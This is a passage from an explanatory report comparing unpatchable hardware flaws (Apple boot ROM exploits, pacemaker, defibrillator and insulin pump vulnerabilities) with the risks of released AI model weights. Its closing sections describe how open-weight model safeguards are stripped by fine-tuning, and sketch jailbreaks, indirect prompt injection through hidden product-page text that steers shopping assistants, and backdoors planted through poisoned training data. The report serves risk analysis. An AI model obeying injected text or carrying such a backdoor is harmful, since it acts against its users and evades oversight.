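Paradigm Shift confirmed that the A12 and A13 are vulnerable and that the A11 is not. It believes the mistake is in the controller's circuitry, but the difference between the chips comes from Apple's software. The A11's boot ROM resets the pointer to the start of the buffer after every packet, so the pointer cannot drift. The A12's boot ROM leaves the reset to the controller.

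The A14 and later chips appear to be safe for a different reason. Apple's chips contain a circuit called DART, which can limit where in memory a peripheral such as the USB controller can write. On the A12 and A13, the boot ROM leaves this circuit in bypass mode, so the controller can write anywhere in the boot ROM's working memory. From the A14 on, the boot ROM seems to configure it correctly, so a pointer outside the buffer does no damage. Paradigm Shift worded this cautiously. OKDiario's *Apple acaba de confirmar una brecha de seguridad en estos modelos* later reported that Apple also considers the A14, the S6, their successors and all Macs unaffected by the exploit.

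The A11's designers probably did not know about the bug. They may have reset the pointer out of caution or habit, and whoever wrote the A12's version could have dropped the step as redundant. If so, Apple unknowingly removed a protection, and a newer chip with stronger defences elsewhere became easier to attack in this one place. Years of safe use in the A11 and earlier chips could not have shown that the controller was safe in the A12, because the controller's safety depended on code outside it.

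HackingPassion's *usbliter8 iphone bootrom exploit*, a post on a personal blog, notes that Synopsys sells this controller to many other chip makers. Paradigm Shift thought the bug might affect many devices but had confirmed an exploitable flaw only in Apple's. Many products with the controller are probably safe, as the A11 is. Each manufacturer has to check how its own boot code handles the pointer and what memory the controller can reach.

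### Forensic use

Among companies, makers of forensic tools took up checkm8 most persistently. Elcomsoft (2019) announced on 2 December, about two months after the exploit came out, that its toolkit could copy the file system and decrypt the stored passwords of certain devices running iOS 12 to 13.3. It relied on checkra1n, a jailbreak that uses checkm8 to remove Apple's restrictions on a phone's software. The toolkit could also copy part of a locked phone's file system without the passcode.

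Investigators want to avoid changing a device that may become evidence, and installing a jailbreak changes it. Elcomsoft therefore rebuilt its method directly on checkm8. Elcomsoft's *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 beta brings forensically-sound checkm8 extraction* describes a version that makes all its changes in working memory and leaves the installed operating system unchanged. The exploit's lack of persistence limits thieves and spies, but it helps investigators preserve evidence. *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official* (Afonin, 2022) announced the finished version for 76 Apple devices in September 2022.

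The passcode remains the main obstacle. *checkra1n part 1 prep*, from the American security training organisation SANS, states that investigators need it to make a full copy. Without it, they get only the data that the phone leaves unencrypted because it needs constant access to it, and almost none of this is the user's own. The passcode may protect some old models less well. Elcomsoft advertises that its product can recover the passcode on the device itself for the iPhone 6 and other products with the A8 and A8X chips, though this is the vendor's own claim.

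System updates have not ended this work. In April, Afonin (2026) announced in *Low-Level Extraction for iOS 17 and 18* that Elcomsoft had extended its checkm8 support to all the latest updates for vulnerable devices. Elcomsoft's *iOS Forensic Toolkit 10.0 expands agent-based extraction up to iOS 18* lists iOS 18.7.5 among them, along with recent software for Apple TV and the HomePod speaker. The entry point stays open when Apple changes the operating system, but toolmakers have to keep adapting their tools, and Elcomsoft notes limitations on some combinations of chip and system version.

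Paradigm Shift's published code was less useful to investigators at first. After taking over a phone, it could only switch on a hardware debugging interface, for which there was little public software, and start a bootloader in a raw format that standard restore tools do not accept. Elcomsoft changed the A12 version so that it could also read and write memory, run functions in the boot ROM and load unsigned software in Apple's normal format. It published these changes on 15 July 2026, within a month of the first public exploit, hoping that others would build on the same version instead of creating incompatible ones.

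### Disclosure and the Magnet lawsuit

axi0mX does not appear to have arranged the release of checkm8 with Apple. Afonin remembered it as a huge surprise to the forensic industry. Apple must have known about the underlying bug, because it had repaired it in iBoot the year before, and its current phones already resisted the exploit. Advance notice would have given Apple time to prepare its customers, but not to repair their phones.

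Paradigm Shift did coordinate its publication with Apple, but there was again little for Apple to repair, since the A14 had apparently closed this route in 2020. As OKDiario explains, Apple can still add obstacles elsewhere in the system and fix the other flaws an attacker would need to reach a user's data. Paradigm Shift advised owners to move to newer hardware. The company said it published partly to improve understanding of boot ROM security, but it may also have had commercial reasons. According to HackingPassion, it sells exploits to defence and law enforcement customers, had never published research before and was hiring iOS researchers at the time.

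On 7 July 2026 Magnet Forensics, a Canadian competitor that makes the GrayKey phone-unlocking tool, sued Paradigm Shift and a former contractor, Mario Del Gaudio, in a federal court in Georgia. It accuses them of misappropriating trade secrets. According to Martin, Magnet says that Del Gaudio worked on Magnet's own secret exploit for the same flaw from November 2023 to November 2024, and that usbliter8 is substantially identical to it. NDTV Profit's *IPhone Hacking Firm Sues Ex-Worker Over Alleged Theft Of Secrets* reports that Magnet had used the flaw to let its customers into iPhones. No court has yet ruled on Magnet's allegations.

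If Magnet's account is right, Temkin's argument for publishing the Switch exploit applies here too, since at least one company had been exploiting the flaw while the owners of A12 and A13 phones did not know about it. Magnet complained that the disclosure alerted Apple and might let it fix the flaw. Apple cannot fix it in phones already sold, though it could make later steps of an extraction harder. The disclosure more certainly hurts Magnet by giving competitors a free exploit for phones that few of them could previously get into.

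The court granted a preliminary injunction that gave Paradigm Shift until 23 July to remove the post and the code. Chawake (2026) reported in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* at the end of July that the post was gone. Elcomsoft had already published its modified version by the deadline, and OKDiario noted in August that archived copies of the original were still available. The order made the exploit somewhat harder for newcomers to find, but it could not take the code away from people who had downloaded it in the preceding five weeks.

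## Pacemakers, defibrillators and insulin pumps with firmware that was hard or impossible to fix

Replacing an insecure heart implant requires an operation on a patient who may depend on it to stay alive, while replacing an insecure phone or games console carries no health risk. In 2017 St. Jude Medical, by then owned by Abbott, released a security fix for its pacemakers, and in 2019 Medtronic disclosed flaws in the radio link of many of its defibrillators. The two companies developed fixes for most of the affected models, but these reached patients slowly and carried small risks of their own. Medtronic also recalled its older MiniMed insulin pumps, which it could replace but not fix.

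A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) can also deliver a strong shock to stop a dangerously fast rhythm. A CRT-D is a defibrillator that also coordinates the heartbeat in patients with heart failure. The generator, which holds the battery and electronics, lies under the skin of the upper chest, and insulated wires called leads run from it into the heart. Doctors change the settings with an external computer called a programmer. Many patients have a home monitor that reads the implant by radio and sends the data to their clinic.

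### Why doctors leave flawed implants in place

Even routine replacement of an implant can seriously harm patients. Bracke and van Gelder (2015), in *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*, reviewed the outcomes of earlier recalls of heart implants for electrical and mechanical faults. In a Canadian study, surgeons replaced the recalled generators of 533 ICD patients, and 5.8% of the patients had major complications, including two who died after an infection made it necessary to remove the leads. The replacements caused more complications than the faulty devices did.

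Scar tissue grows around leads, which makes them more dangerous to remove than generators. In one study of a recalled Medtronic lead, 8.1% of extractions caused major complications. After another manufacturer, Telectronics, warned that a wire in its Accufix lead could break, more patients died from the hurried interventions that followed than from broken wires.

*Incidence and Predictors of Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Therapies After Generator Replacement*, a pooled analysis of 31,640 patients, found complications in about 6% of procedures. It notes that patients are often frailer at a replacement than at their first implant, and that infection risk rises each time a surgeon reopens the pocket under the skin.

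Doctors therefore often leave a device in place even when they know it has a defect. Some Abbott defibrillators had batteries that could run down early. Abbott's 2018 letter to doctors, *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates*, advised replacing a device only after it gave a warning, because replacement harmed patients more often than the battery defect did. The argument against surgery is stronger for a security flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* points out that replacement would also have been slow, leaving St. Jude's patients at risk while the company built new devices and doctors implanted them.

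Updating the firmware avoids surgery, but it interrupts a device that the patient may need at that moment. According to Abbott's letter, a defibrillator stops pacing for one to three seconds at the start of the update, then runs for about three minutes in a backup mode that paces the heart at 67 beats per minute and cannot deliver a shock. The programming device will not start the update if the patient's heart is already beating fast, and Abbott told clinics to keep an external defibrillator at hand. If the update fails, the defibrillator may stay in backup mode or lose the settings the doctor chose for the patient.

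### Medtronic's Conexus radio protocol

Medtronic's defibrillators communicated with programmers and home monitors through Conexus, the company's own radio protocol. Security researchers from Belgium, Britain and a private company found that Conexus had no authentication, authorisation or encryption, so an implant could not check who had sent a command or whether the sender was allowed to give it. Medtronic and the FDA published warnings on 21 March 2019. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, explains in *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)* that the protocol includes commands for reading and writing the implant's memory. An attacker could listen to the traffic, replay or alter messages, and write to any valid memory location in the device. CISA scored the missing authentication at 9.3 out of 10 for severity, compared with 6.8 for the Switch flaw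 and 5.6 for checkm8.

An attacker needs a Medtronic monitor or programmer, or a software-defined radio (a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer), and has to be close to the patient. According to Medtronic (2019), the range is usually 6 metres or less, and the implant cannot be reached from the internet. The implant's radio also has to be on. In a clinic, a health worker in the same room has to activate it. At home, it switches on briefly for scheduled transmissions and alerts, at times an outsider would find hard to predict.

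CISA rated the attack's complexity as low, while Medtronic wrote that harming a patient would take detailed knowledge of medical devices, wireless telemetry and the heart's electrical behaviour. Both can be right. Nothing checks the commands, so anyone with the equipment can easily send one, but it is harder to work out which memory change would have a particular effect on the heart. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the device might need less knowledge than Medtronic suggested.

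Medtronic released patches for different models between January 2020 and June 2021, as it finished them and regulators approved them.

| Date of release | Product lines |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Brava CRT-D, Evera, Evera MRI, Mirro MRI, Primo MRI, Viva |
| June 2020 | Visia AF, Visia AF MRI; in the United States only, Amplia MRI, Claria MRI and Compia MRI |
| April 2021 | Protecta |
| June 2021 | Amplia MRI, Claria MRI and Compia MRI in other countries whose regulators had approved the patch |
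| None by June 2021 | Concerto, Concerto II, Consulta, Maximo II, Nayamed ND, Secura, Virtuoso, Virtuoso II |

Medtronic called the Protecta patch the "final update" for a subset of its devices, but CISA's advisory on the same patch said Medtronic was developing more. Medtronic gave no reason for leaving out the eight device lines in the last row of the table. Those devices may have been unable to take a patch, or Medtronic may have decided that patching them was not worth the work. Patients were left with unpatched devices either way, but Medtronic could have changed that only in the second case.

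The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices, Programmers, and Home Monitors* (2019) advised doctors not to replace an implant solely because of these flaws. The devices had no setting that let doctors switch off the Conexus radio. The FDA told patients to keep their home monitors plugged in, even though the monitors used the insecure protocol, because it judged that the benefits of monitoring outweighed the practical risk of an attack. Medtronic listed those benefits as earlier detection of abnormal rhythms, fewer hospital visits and better survival.

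Patients were also advised to accept monitors only from Medtronic or their clinic, use them in private places, connect nothing unapproved to the USB ports, and report anything strange. These precautions make it harder to tamper with a monitor or misuse it, but they do not stop a person nearby who brings their own radio. Without a patch or an external radio shield, a patient could do little about such a person. Medtronic did reduce how long the radio was active, and it checked for unusual activity.

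Implants received the patches automatically at the next clinic visit, when the doctor's programming device read their data. Patients did not have to make a decision, and those who wanted to know whether their implant had been updated had to ask the doctor. Abbott's updates had to be started by the doctor, and far fewer patients received them than could have.

### The St. Jude and Abbott updates

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that hackers could attack St. Jude's implants through Merlin@home, the company's home transmitter. The security company MedSec had identified the flaws. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* describes three vulnerabilities in the pacemakers.

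- The pacemaker authenticated commands with a key and a time stamp, but a nearby attacker could bypass the check and send commands of their own.
- It accepted an unlimited number of radio "wake-up" commands, so an attacker could drain the battery by sending them repeatedly.
- The Accent and Anthem models sent patient information without encryption.

CISA judged that an attack would take a high level of skill. Researchers had demonstrated attacks publicly, but nobody had published working code.

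The company first released a patch for the home transmitters, which it could update over the network, by January 2017. It released new firmware for the pacemakers in August 2017 and for the defibrillators in April 2018. The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) classed the pacemaker update as a recall, although patients kept their devices, because American regulators use the word for repairs as well as returns. The recall covered 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The new firmware required authorisation from any equipment trying to communicate with the pacemaker, limited the commands the pacemaker would accept by radio, and added protection against repeated wake-up commands.

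To get this firmware, the patient had to visit a clinic, where a health worker held a wand over the implant for about three minutes while a programming device transferred the new version. The FDA asked doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit and to consider how much the patient depended on pacing, how old the device was and what the patient wanted. For patients who relied completely on pacing, it suggested doing the update at a facility that could provide temporary pacing and a new generator if the update failed.

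All of St. Jude's radio-equipped pacemakers could take the new firmware, but two older defibrillator lines, Current and Promote, could not. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories Defibrillator* attributes this to "technology limitations". Doctors could instead use the programmer to switch off the implant's radio permanently. This prevents radio attacks, much as Cisco's software closed the recovery mode in its conference equipment, but it also stops the patient from using the radio transmitter for home monitoring. Abbott's medical advisers recommended against switching off the radio for most patients, because home monitoring improved survival.

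The evidence for that advice was fairly weak. Abbott cited two conference presentations from 2014, both based on existing patient records, and acknowledged their limitations. Patients who keep up with monitoring may also take better care of themselves in other ways, which would make monitoring look more effective than it is. Even so, the risk of an attack was so uncertain that a modest benefit from monitoring could justify leaving the radio on. Patients with a Current or Promote device had this choice, but Medtronic's patients did not.

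Abbott updated nearly all the transmitters in use, because they received the patch automatically. But its *Clinical Update* (2019) estimated that only about 25% of the company's active pacemakers and defibrillators had the new firmware by September 2019, two years after the first release. Doctors had little reason to hurry when no attack had harmed a patient, and a cautious patient could reasonably put the update off. Open-weight developers can expect a similar gap in update rates between deployers and people who run their own copies.

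Updating the transmitter without updating the implant may also have caused unnecessary shocks in one patient. An Elsevier press release, *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022), describes the case, which Qian, Channels and colleagues reported in a medical journal. A woman came to an emergency department after her Abbott defibrillator shocked her twice without warning symptoms. Her transmitter had the patch, but her implant still had the old firmware. The two devices connected and disconnected several times in a short period, which the implant treated as a possible attack, and it went into a backup mode. Unlike the mode used during updates, this one gave a shock for any heart rate above 146 beats per minute. The patient had a rhythm disorder that sometimes took her heart rate above 150, so the doctors concluded that the shocks were probably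 unnecessary.

This was the first reported case, and the implant had recorded no heart trace during the shocks, so the proposed cause is likely but not certain. Almost three quarters of the affected Abbott defibrillators were still being used with the same combination of new transmitter software and old firmware. A patient who postponed the firmware update to avoid its risks could therefore face another risk, unrelated to attackers.

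### Expected update failures and the risk of attack

When the FDA announced the pacemaker update, it published failure rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. If all 465,000 American patients had received the new firmware, and it had failed as often as the earlier ones, the expected numbers would have been:

| Result of the update | Earlier rate | Expected among 465,000 pacemakers |
|---|---|---|
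| The update is incomplete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its current settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

A doctor can notice and correct the first two problems at the clinic. A complete loss of function is much more serious, especially for a patient whose heart does not beat reliably without pacing.

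Replacing all the pacemakers would clearly have been worse than updating them. Bracke and van Gelder cite a Danish registry in which 2.9% of patients had an infection after planned replacement of a pacemaker generator. At that rate, 465,000 replacements would cause about 13,500 infections, nearly a thousand times the expected number of complete failures from the update. An infection is a different harm from a failed pacemaker, and the Danish rate may not apply everywhere, but the gap is too large for either point to change the conclusion.

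The choice between updating and doing nothing is less clear. If an attack is as harmful as a complete failure, and we ignore the smaller problems, the update reduces harm only if it prevents more than 14 attacks among these patients over the remaining life of their pacemakers. Each patient's chance of an attack would have to be more than about 1 in 33,000, or about 1 in 330,000 a year if the pacemaker has ten years of use left.

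Nobody had recorded an attack. For ordinary accidents, statisticians can still estimate an upper limit on the risk from a count of zero. If an event has probability *p* for each of *n* independent patients, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 465,000 patients, that limit is about 1 in 155,000, or at most about three attacks in a period as long as the one observed. Taken at face value, this would make the update look more dangerous than the attacks over that period.

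The calculation fails for attacks because they are not independent accidents. One person could write a working exploit and share it, putting many patients at risk at once, and a politician or a witness might be at far more risk than the average patient. The count of zero is also unreliable. Bracke and van Gelder explain that no one can know how many people faulty leads have killed, because doctors do not systematically read the data from implants after a patient dies. They could miss an attack for the same reason. The figures also don't account for the fact that a doctor with emergency equipment is present when an update fails, whereas an attack might happen somewhere without one, such as on a bus.

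In a 2018 letter, Abbott reported that 0.62% of pacemaker updates had been incomplete, almost four times the earlier figure. These pacemakers stayed in backup mode until Abbott's technicians helped restore the old firmware or finish the update, which they managed in every case. There were no serious adverse events. By November 2019 doctors had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide, and Abbott counted complications in 0.032% of updates, or about 130. Most were discomfort while the device was in backup mode. In about 0.004% of updates, or 16, the patient needed further surgery.

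In 2018 Abbott reported discomfort in 0.14% of pacemaker patients, but in 2019 it reported only 0.050% for pacemaker complications of every kind. Problems may have become rarer as doctors gained experience, or Abbott may have changed what it counted. Both figures also come from the company that made the devices and wanted doctors to install the firmware.

Some of the operations were a direct result of the update. A few defibrillators had an existing fault in their telemetry hardware that could leave them permanently in backup mode after an update. Doctors had to remove some of these devices, which the firmware was supposed to make unnecessary. Abbott prepared new programmer software to detect the fault before an update began. All the documented injuries in the St. Jude and Abbott cases came from security measures, since nobody had recorded an attack. Abbott and the FDA still recommended the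 update for every eligible patient. That is defensible, because the harm from updates was small and an attack could become much more likely without warning, but the available numbers are not enough to prove that the recommendation was right.

### The MiniMed recall

The recalled MiniMed pumps received radio signals from blood glucose meters and other equipment, and a stranger nearby could use that radio link to change the dose. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. The American College of Physicians (2019) reported that the June 2019 recall might affect about 4,000 patients in the United States.

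The FDA did not explain in its warning why Medtronic could not update the pumps, and its recall record lists the cause only as "Device Design". For the most recent models on the list of affected products, the recall covered only older software, such as version 2.4A or lower on the Paradigm 523 and 723. Medtronic had apparently made pumps of the same models with later software that did not need recalling, but it could not install that software on pumps already sold. If so, these pumps resembled the early Switch consoles, which Nintendo could fix in the factory but not in customers' homes.

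American Pharmaceutical Review's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Potential Cybersecurity Risks* reported that the FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, for products that may cause serious injury or death. Patients had to check their pump's model and software version and ask a doctor to prescribe a different pump, which Medtronic provided. RAPS noted that Medtronic directed American patients to the MiniMed 670G, a newer pump that adjusts part of the insulin delivery automatically. Patients in other countries received letters with local instructions.

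While they waited, patients were to keep the pump and its accessories with them, keep its serial number private and connect it only to other Medtronic products. They were also to watch their blood glucose closely and cancel any bolus, or single dose of insulin, they had not requested. The last two precautions could limit harm from an attack already under way because pump users, unlike patients with heart implants, can see a wrong dose and stop it.

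The new pump had a security flaw too. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity*, the agency warned in September 2022 that someone nearby could access MiniMed 600 series pumps, including the 670G, and make them deliver too much or too little insulin. The attacker had to be nearby while the patient was pairing the pump with another component, so there were far fewer opportunities for an attack than with the old pump. The exchange still made patients safer, but like the owners who replaced an iPhone X with an iPhone XR, they had exchanged a known flaw for one that nobody had yet disclosed.

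### Devices that cannot take an update and devices that wait for one

Only some of these devices were impossible to patch. The others could be updated, but patients waited months or years for the company to write the update, regulators to approve it, or a clinic to install it.

| Devices | Could they take a security update? | What patients could do |
|---|---|---|
| Medtronic defibrillators with a Conexus patch | Yes, but the first patches took ten months and the last more than two years | Continue as before and receive the patch at a clinic visit |
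| The eight Conexus lines without a patch by June 2021 | Unclear | Continue to use the implant and monitor |
| St. Jude and Abbott pacemakers and newer defibrillators | Yes, but only about a quarter had it by September 2019 | Accept the update or postpone it |
| Abbott's Current and Promote defibrillators | No | Keep the radio on, or switch it off permanently and lose radio monitoring |
| The recalled MiniMed pumps | No | Exchange the pump |

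More clinic visits, or updates that install automatically during a visit, will protect more people whose devices are slow to get patched. Neither will help the owner of a Current defibrillator, who can get newer firmware only with a new implant. The best time to replace the defibrillator is still usually when its battery runs out, because the patient needs an operation then anyway.

In December 2021 the FDA reported flaws in Fresenius Kabi's Agilia Connect system, which hospitals use to manage infusion pumps. The company released new software for the affected components, but about 1,200 pumps also needed hardware changes.

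*Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) counts 18 FDA cybersecurity warnings between June 2013 and January 2025. The last concerned Contec and Epsimed monitors, which display patients' vital signs in hospitals and homes, and was still the newest on the FDA's list in September 2026. The agency knew of no injury, death or deliberate attack in any of the listed cases.

Manufacturers still prefer to make repairs outside the body when they can. Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (May 2026) notified doctors of a software fault, not a security flaw, in the programmer for its Aveir leadless pacemaker. If the radio link dropped out during one type of test, the programmer could fail to send the command that ended the test. The pacemaker would then keep sending pulses too weak to make the heart beat until the link closed completely. Abbott fixed the fault in the programmer's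 software and did not have to update any implants.

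## How released model weights resemble a boot ROM, and how they differ

Engineers could identify the exact flaws in the Switch and in St. Jude's pacemakers. The console's boot ROM used the wrong length when copying data, and an attacker could bypass the pacemaker's check on incoming commands. Flaws in an AI model can seldom be identified so exactly. The model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and *Can Open Be Too Open?* points out that nobody can clearly link particular numbers to particular behaviour. Some dangers of published weights also do not come from a mistake.

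Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison between open weights and boot ROMs. Most writers compare open models with open-source software. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) found that only some of the lessons of open-source software apply to open models, and *Can Open Be Too Open?* is more sceptical. The hardware parallels below are untested inferences from the console, phone and implant cases.

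### What can be wrong with published weights

The best-known weakness of released weights is that anyone who holds them can remove the model's safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, but this training is shallow. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model from Meta for less than $200 of computing. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but has become far more accessible and popular in recent months. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes gaps in even the best protections now available. People who don't want to remove the safeguards themselves can download a model that has already been altered.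 Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models modified specifically to disable safeguards.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the models in August 2025, warns that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals or to cause harm directly, "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". Nintendo and Apple gave no such warning when they sold their devices, presumably because they did not yet know about the flaws. An open-weight developer knows before release that people will be able to remove the safeguards.

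Some inputs defeat a model's training without changing the weights. A jailbreak is a request that gets the model to give an answer it was trained not to give. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read for someone else. *Can Open Be Too Open?* gives the example of a vendor who hides text on a product page so that automated shopping assistants buy a more expensive product. Closed models have these weaknesses too, but someone with the weights can study the model's internal workings to find such inputs. Attacks developed this way can work better than the best attacks developed without that access.

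A model may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An outsider can plant one by posting text where developers collect training data, and a few poisoned documents may be enough. An employee or a dishonest developer can plant one during training. Somebody can also add a backdoor to a clean model and offer the altered copy under the original name. Users can detect this substitution by comparing the file's hash with the original's. A backdoor in the original is much harder to find, and researchers have shown that a backdoor can in theory be undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights.

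Models memorise some of their training data, which can include personal information. Publishing the weights may not make this much worse, because attackers can already extract training data from closed models by sending ordinary queries. Tests for whether a particular record was in the training data are only marginally stronger against open-weight models than against closed ones. These tests are generally weak against large general-purpose models but work better against fine-tuned ones. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on patient records and shared the weights might therefore expose more than the original developer had.

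A model can also be dangerous because it works well. One that can help a biologist find out why an experiment failed may also be able to help someone trying to make a weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The highest-scoring models, some of them open, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A test score doesn't show how much a model would help in a real laboratory. Even so, the concern has no counterpart in the boot ROM cases, because a Switch under its owner's full control is still only a small computer.

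These problems are also harder to repair than the hardware flaws, even for the developer. Nvidia corrected the Switch's ROM by changing one instruction, though it could do this only before a console was sold. *Can Open Be Too Open?* finds that the cheaper ways to repair a model, such as more fine-tuning or training it to "unlearn" something, are unreliable and sometimes only hide the problem better. The only way to be certain that a vulnerability is gone is to retrain the model from scratch, which is expensive. Even a retrained model may produce unsafe answers, because it generates new text each time. A developer that keeps its weights private has the same difficulty, but it can filter the model's answers while it works on a repair.

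### What happened when companies tried to withdraw a model

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people who had already downloaded the model put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, but Microsoft could no longer find out before other people had it.

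OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had added WizardLM-2 to its service just before Microsoft withdrew the model. OctoAI kept offering it as an experimental model named "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and ran its own toxicity tests. The name was accurate, since Microsoft had made WizardLM-2 by fine-tuning a model from Mistral AI, but anyone searching for "WizardLM-2" would have missed this copy.

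The best-known page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, was on Hugging Face under the account of Runway, an AI company. That page disappeared in August 2024, and muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, warned other users to get the model elsewhere. On 30 August another user, dn6, said that some software still worked for people who had saved the model on their own computers, but could no longer configure itself automatically for those who had not. When aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for access to the missing page, someone pointed to another page with the same content. Hugging Face still listed that community copy in November 2025, with a download count of 2.36 million. The takedown mainly inconvenienced people who had relied on the official page, and anyone who wanted to misuse the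 model could easily find another copy.

Announcing a removal in advance gives people time to make copies. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, said it would ban models designed to recreate the likeness of real people, which users had used to make nonconsensual pornography. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users organised an archive, and 404 Media later reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of the banned models.

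Around the beginning of November 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a Google website where developers could try it, but did not try to withdraw the weights. The removal came after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google said Gemma was for developers and researchers and was not meant to answer factual questions (Fortune, 2025). Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) noted that developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface.

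Senator Marsha Blackburn replied that removing Gemma from AI Studio had not contained it, because developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from her office, quotes her demand that Google shut its models down completely until it could control them. Google could have done this with Gemini, which runs on its own servers. It could also have stopped distributing Gemma, but it could not switch off the copies in other companies' products.

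Casper and colleagues accept that taking a model down can make it much less accessible, particularly when people depend on a company to run it. But the developer cannot choose who loses access.

### Comparing weights with the hardware point by point

Once Nintendo had corrected its production, the number of vulnerable consoles could only fall. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, so the number of copies can keep rising after the developer stops distributing the model. The copies are also hard to count. Blackburn's letter refers to more than 200 million people who had downloaded Gemma, but this is probably the number of downloads, and one company may download the same model many times.

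**Physical access.** An attacker needs a cable and the victim's device to use Fusée Gelée or checkm8, and this requirement gave owners most of their protection. Someone who misuses a model needs only their own copy, and the victim may live in another country and never have used the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls managing this misuse a shared international interest.

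The nearest thing to a physical barrier is the cost of running a large model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware required at least eight high-end graphics processors, costing about $200,000 before the servers, and added that renting is often easier. The smaller gpt-oss-120b fits on one such processor, and gpt-oss-20b can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Unlike a locked cabinet around a factory controller, these costs do not give any particular victim a way to protect himself.

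Flawed hardware gradually goes out of use as consoles break, people replace their phones and implants run out of battery. Weights do not wear out, but they do become outdated, and an attacker may prefer a newer model that can do more. How much this reduces the risk from an old model depends on the kind of harm. ZXC172, in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major generations behind, yet people evidently still wanted it in 2025. If a model can give useful help with a weapon today, the same file can still do so in ten years, when the computers needed to run it will probably be cheaper. By then society may also have better defences against such a weapon.

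**Derived models.** Developers build new models from old ones, whereas a faulty Switch does not produce other faulty consoles. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the new models inherit flaws from the old ones, and Tse and colleagues add that if many applications depend on a few base models, a single flaw can make them all fail together.

The closest hardware parallel is the Synopsys USB controller, whose bug is harmful in Apple's A12 and A13 chips but not in the A11. A derived model may likewise be unaffected by a flaw in its parent because fine-tuning has changed the weights, so each developer has to test its own version. Synopsys knows which companies license its designs, but open models often pass through many parties in several countries. Casper and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to tell who is responsible for a harm. It must also be difficult to know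 whom to warn.

Lu had to break into his own Shield TV to repair it, but a person with a model's weights can change them without an exploit. This freedom has limited use for repairs because, as Nobel and colleagues explain, fine-tuning only adjusts what is already in the model. To retrain it or change its architecture, a holder would need the training data and configuration, which most developers don't release. A company that finds a deep flaw in an open model may therefore have to ask the original developer for help, much as it would with a closed one.

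Well-meaning users can also weaken a released model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that standard tests often fail to show this. By contrast, the owner of an unmodified iPhone cannot accidentally damage its boot ROM.

Patch diffing, which compares code before and after a repair, led axi0mX to the checkm8 flaw because Apple had changed only a small part of a fairly small program. Comparing a corrected model with the original is unlikely to reveal as much. If the developer retrains the model, almost all of the weights change, and the differences do not show which behaviour the developer wanted to correct. If the developer only fine-tunes it, the comparison is more useful, but someone would still have to work out what the changes do.

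An attacker has easier ways to learn from the new version. He can read the developer's description of the improvements, or send both models the same requests and compare the answers. If the developer also publishes its training data, he can compare the old and new datasets to see which documents the developer removed.

No attack of this kind seems to have been documented, but there is related evidence that knowledge about one model can help attackers exploit another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that vulnerabilities found in open models can expose vulnerabilities in closed ones, and attacks developed with access to one model's weights sometimes work on unrelated models. An open-weight developer should therefore assume that a detailed account of a repair will help attackers who still have the old weights. This matters most for jailbreaks and backdoors. A new release reveals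 little about removable safeguards, because attackers already know they can remove them.

### Whether the holder is the attacker or the victim

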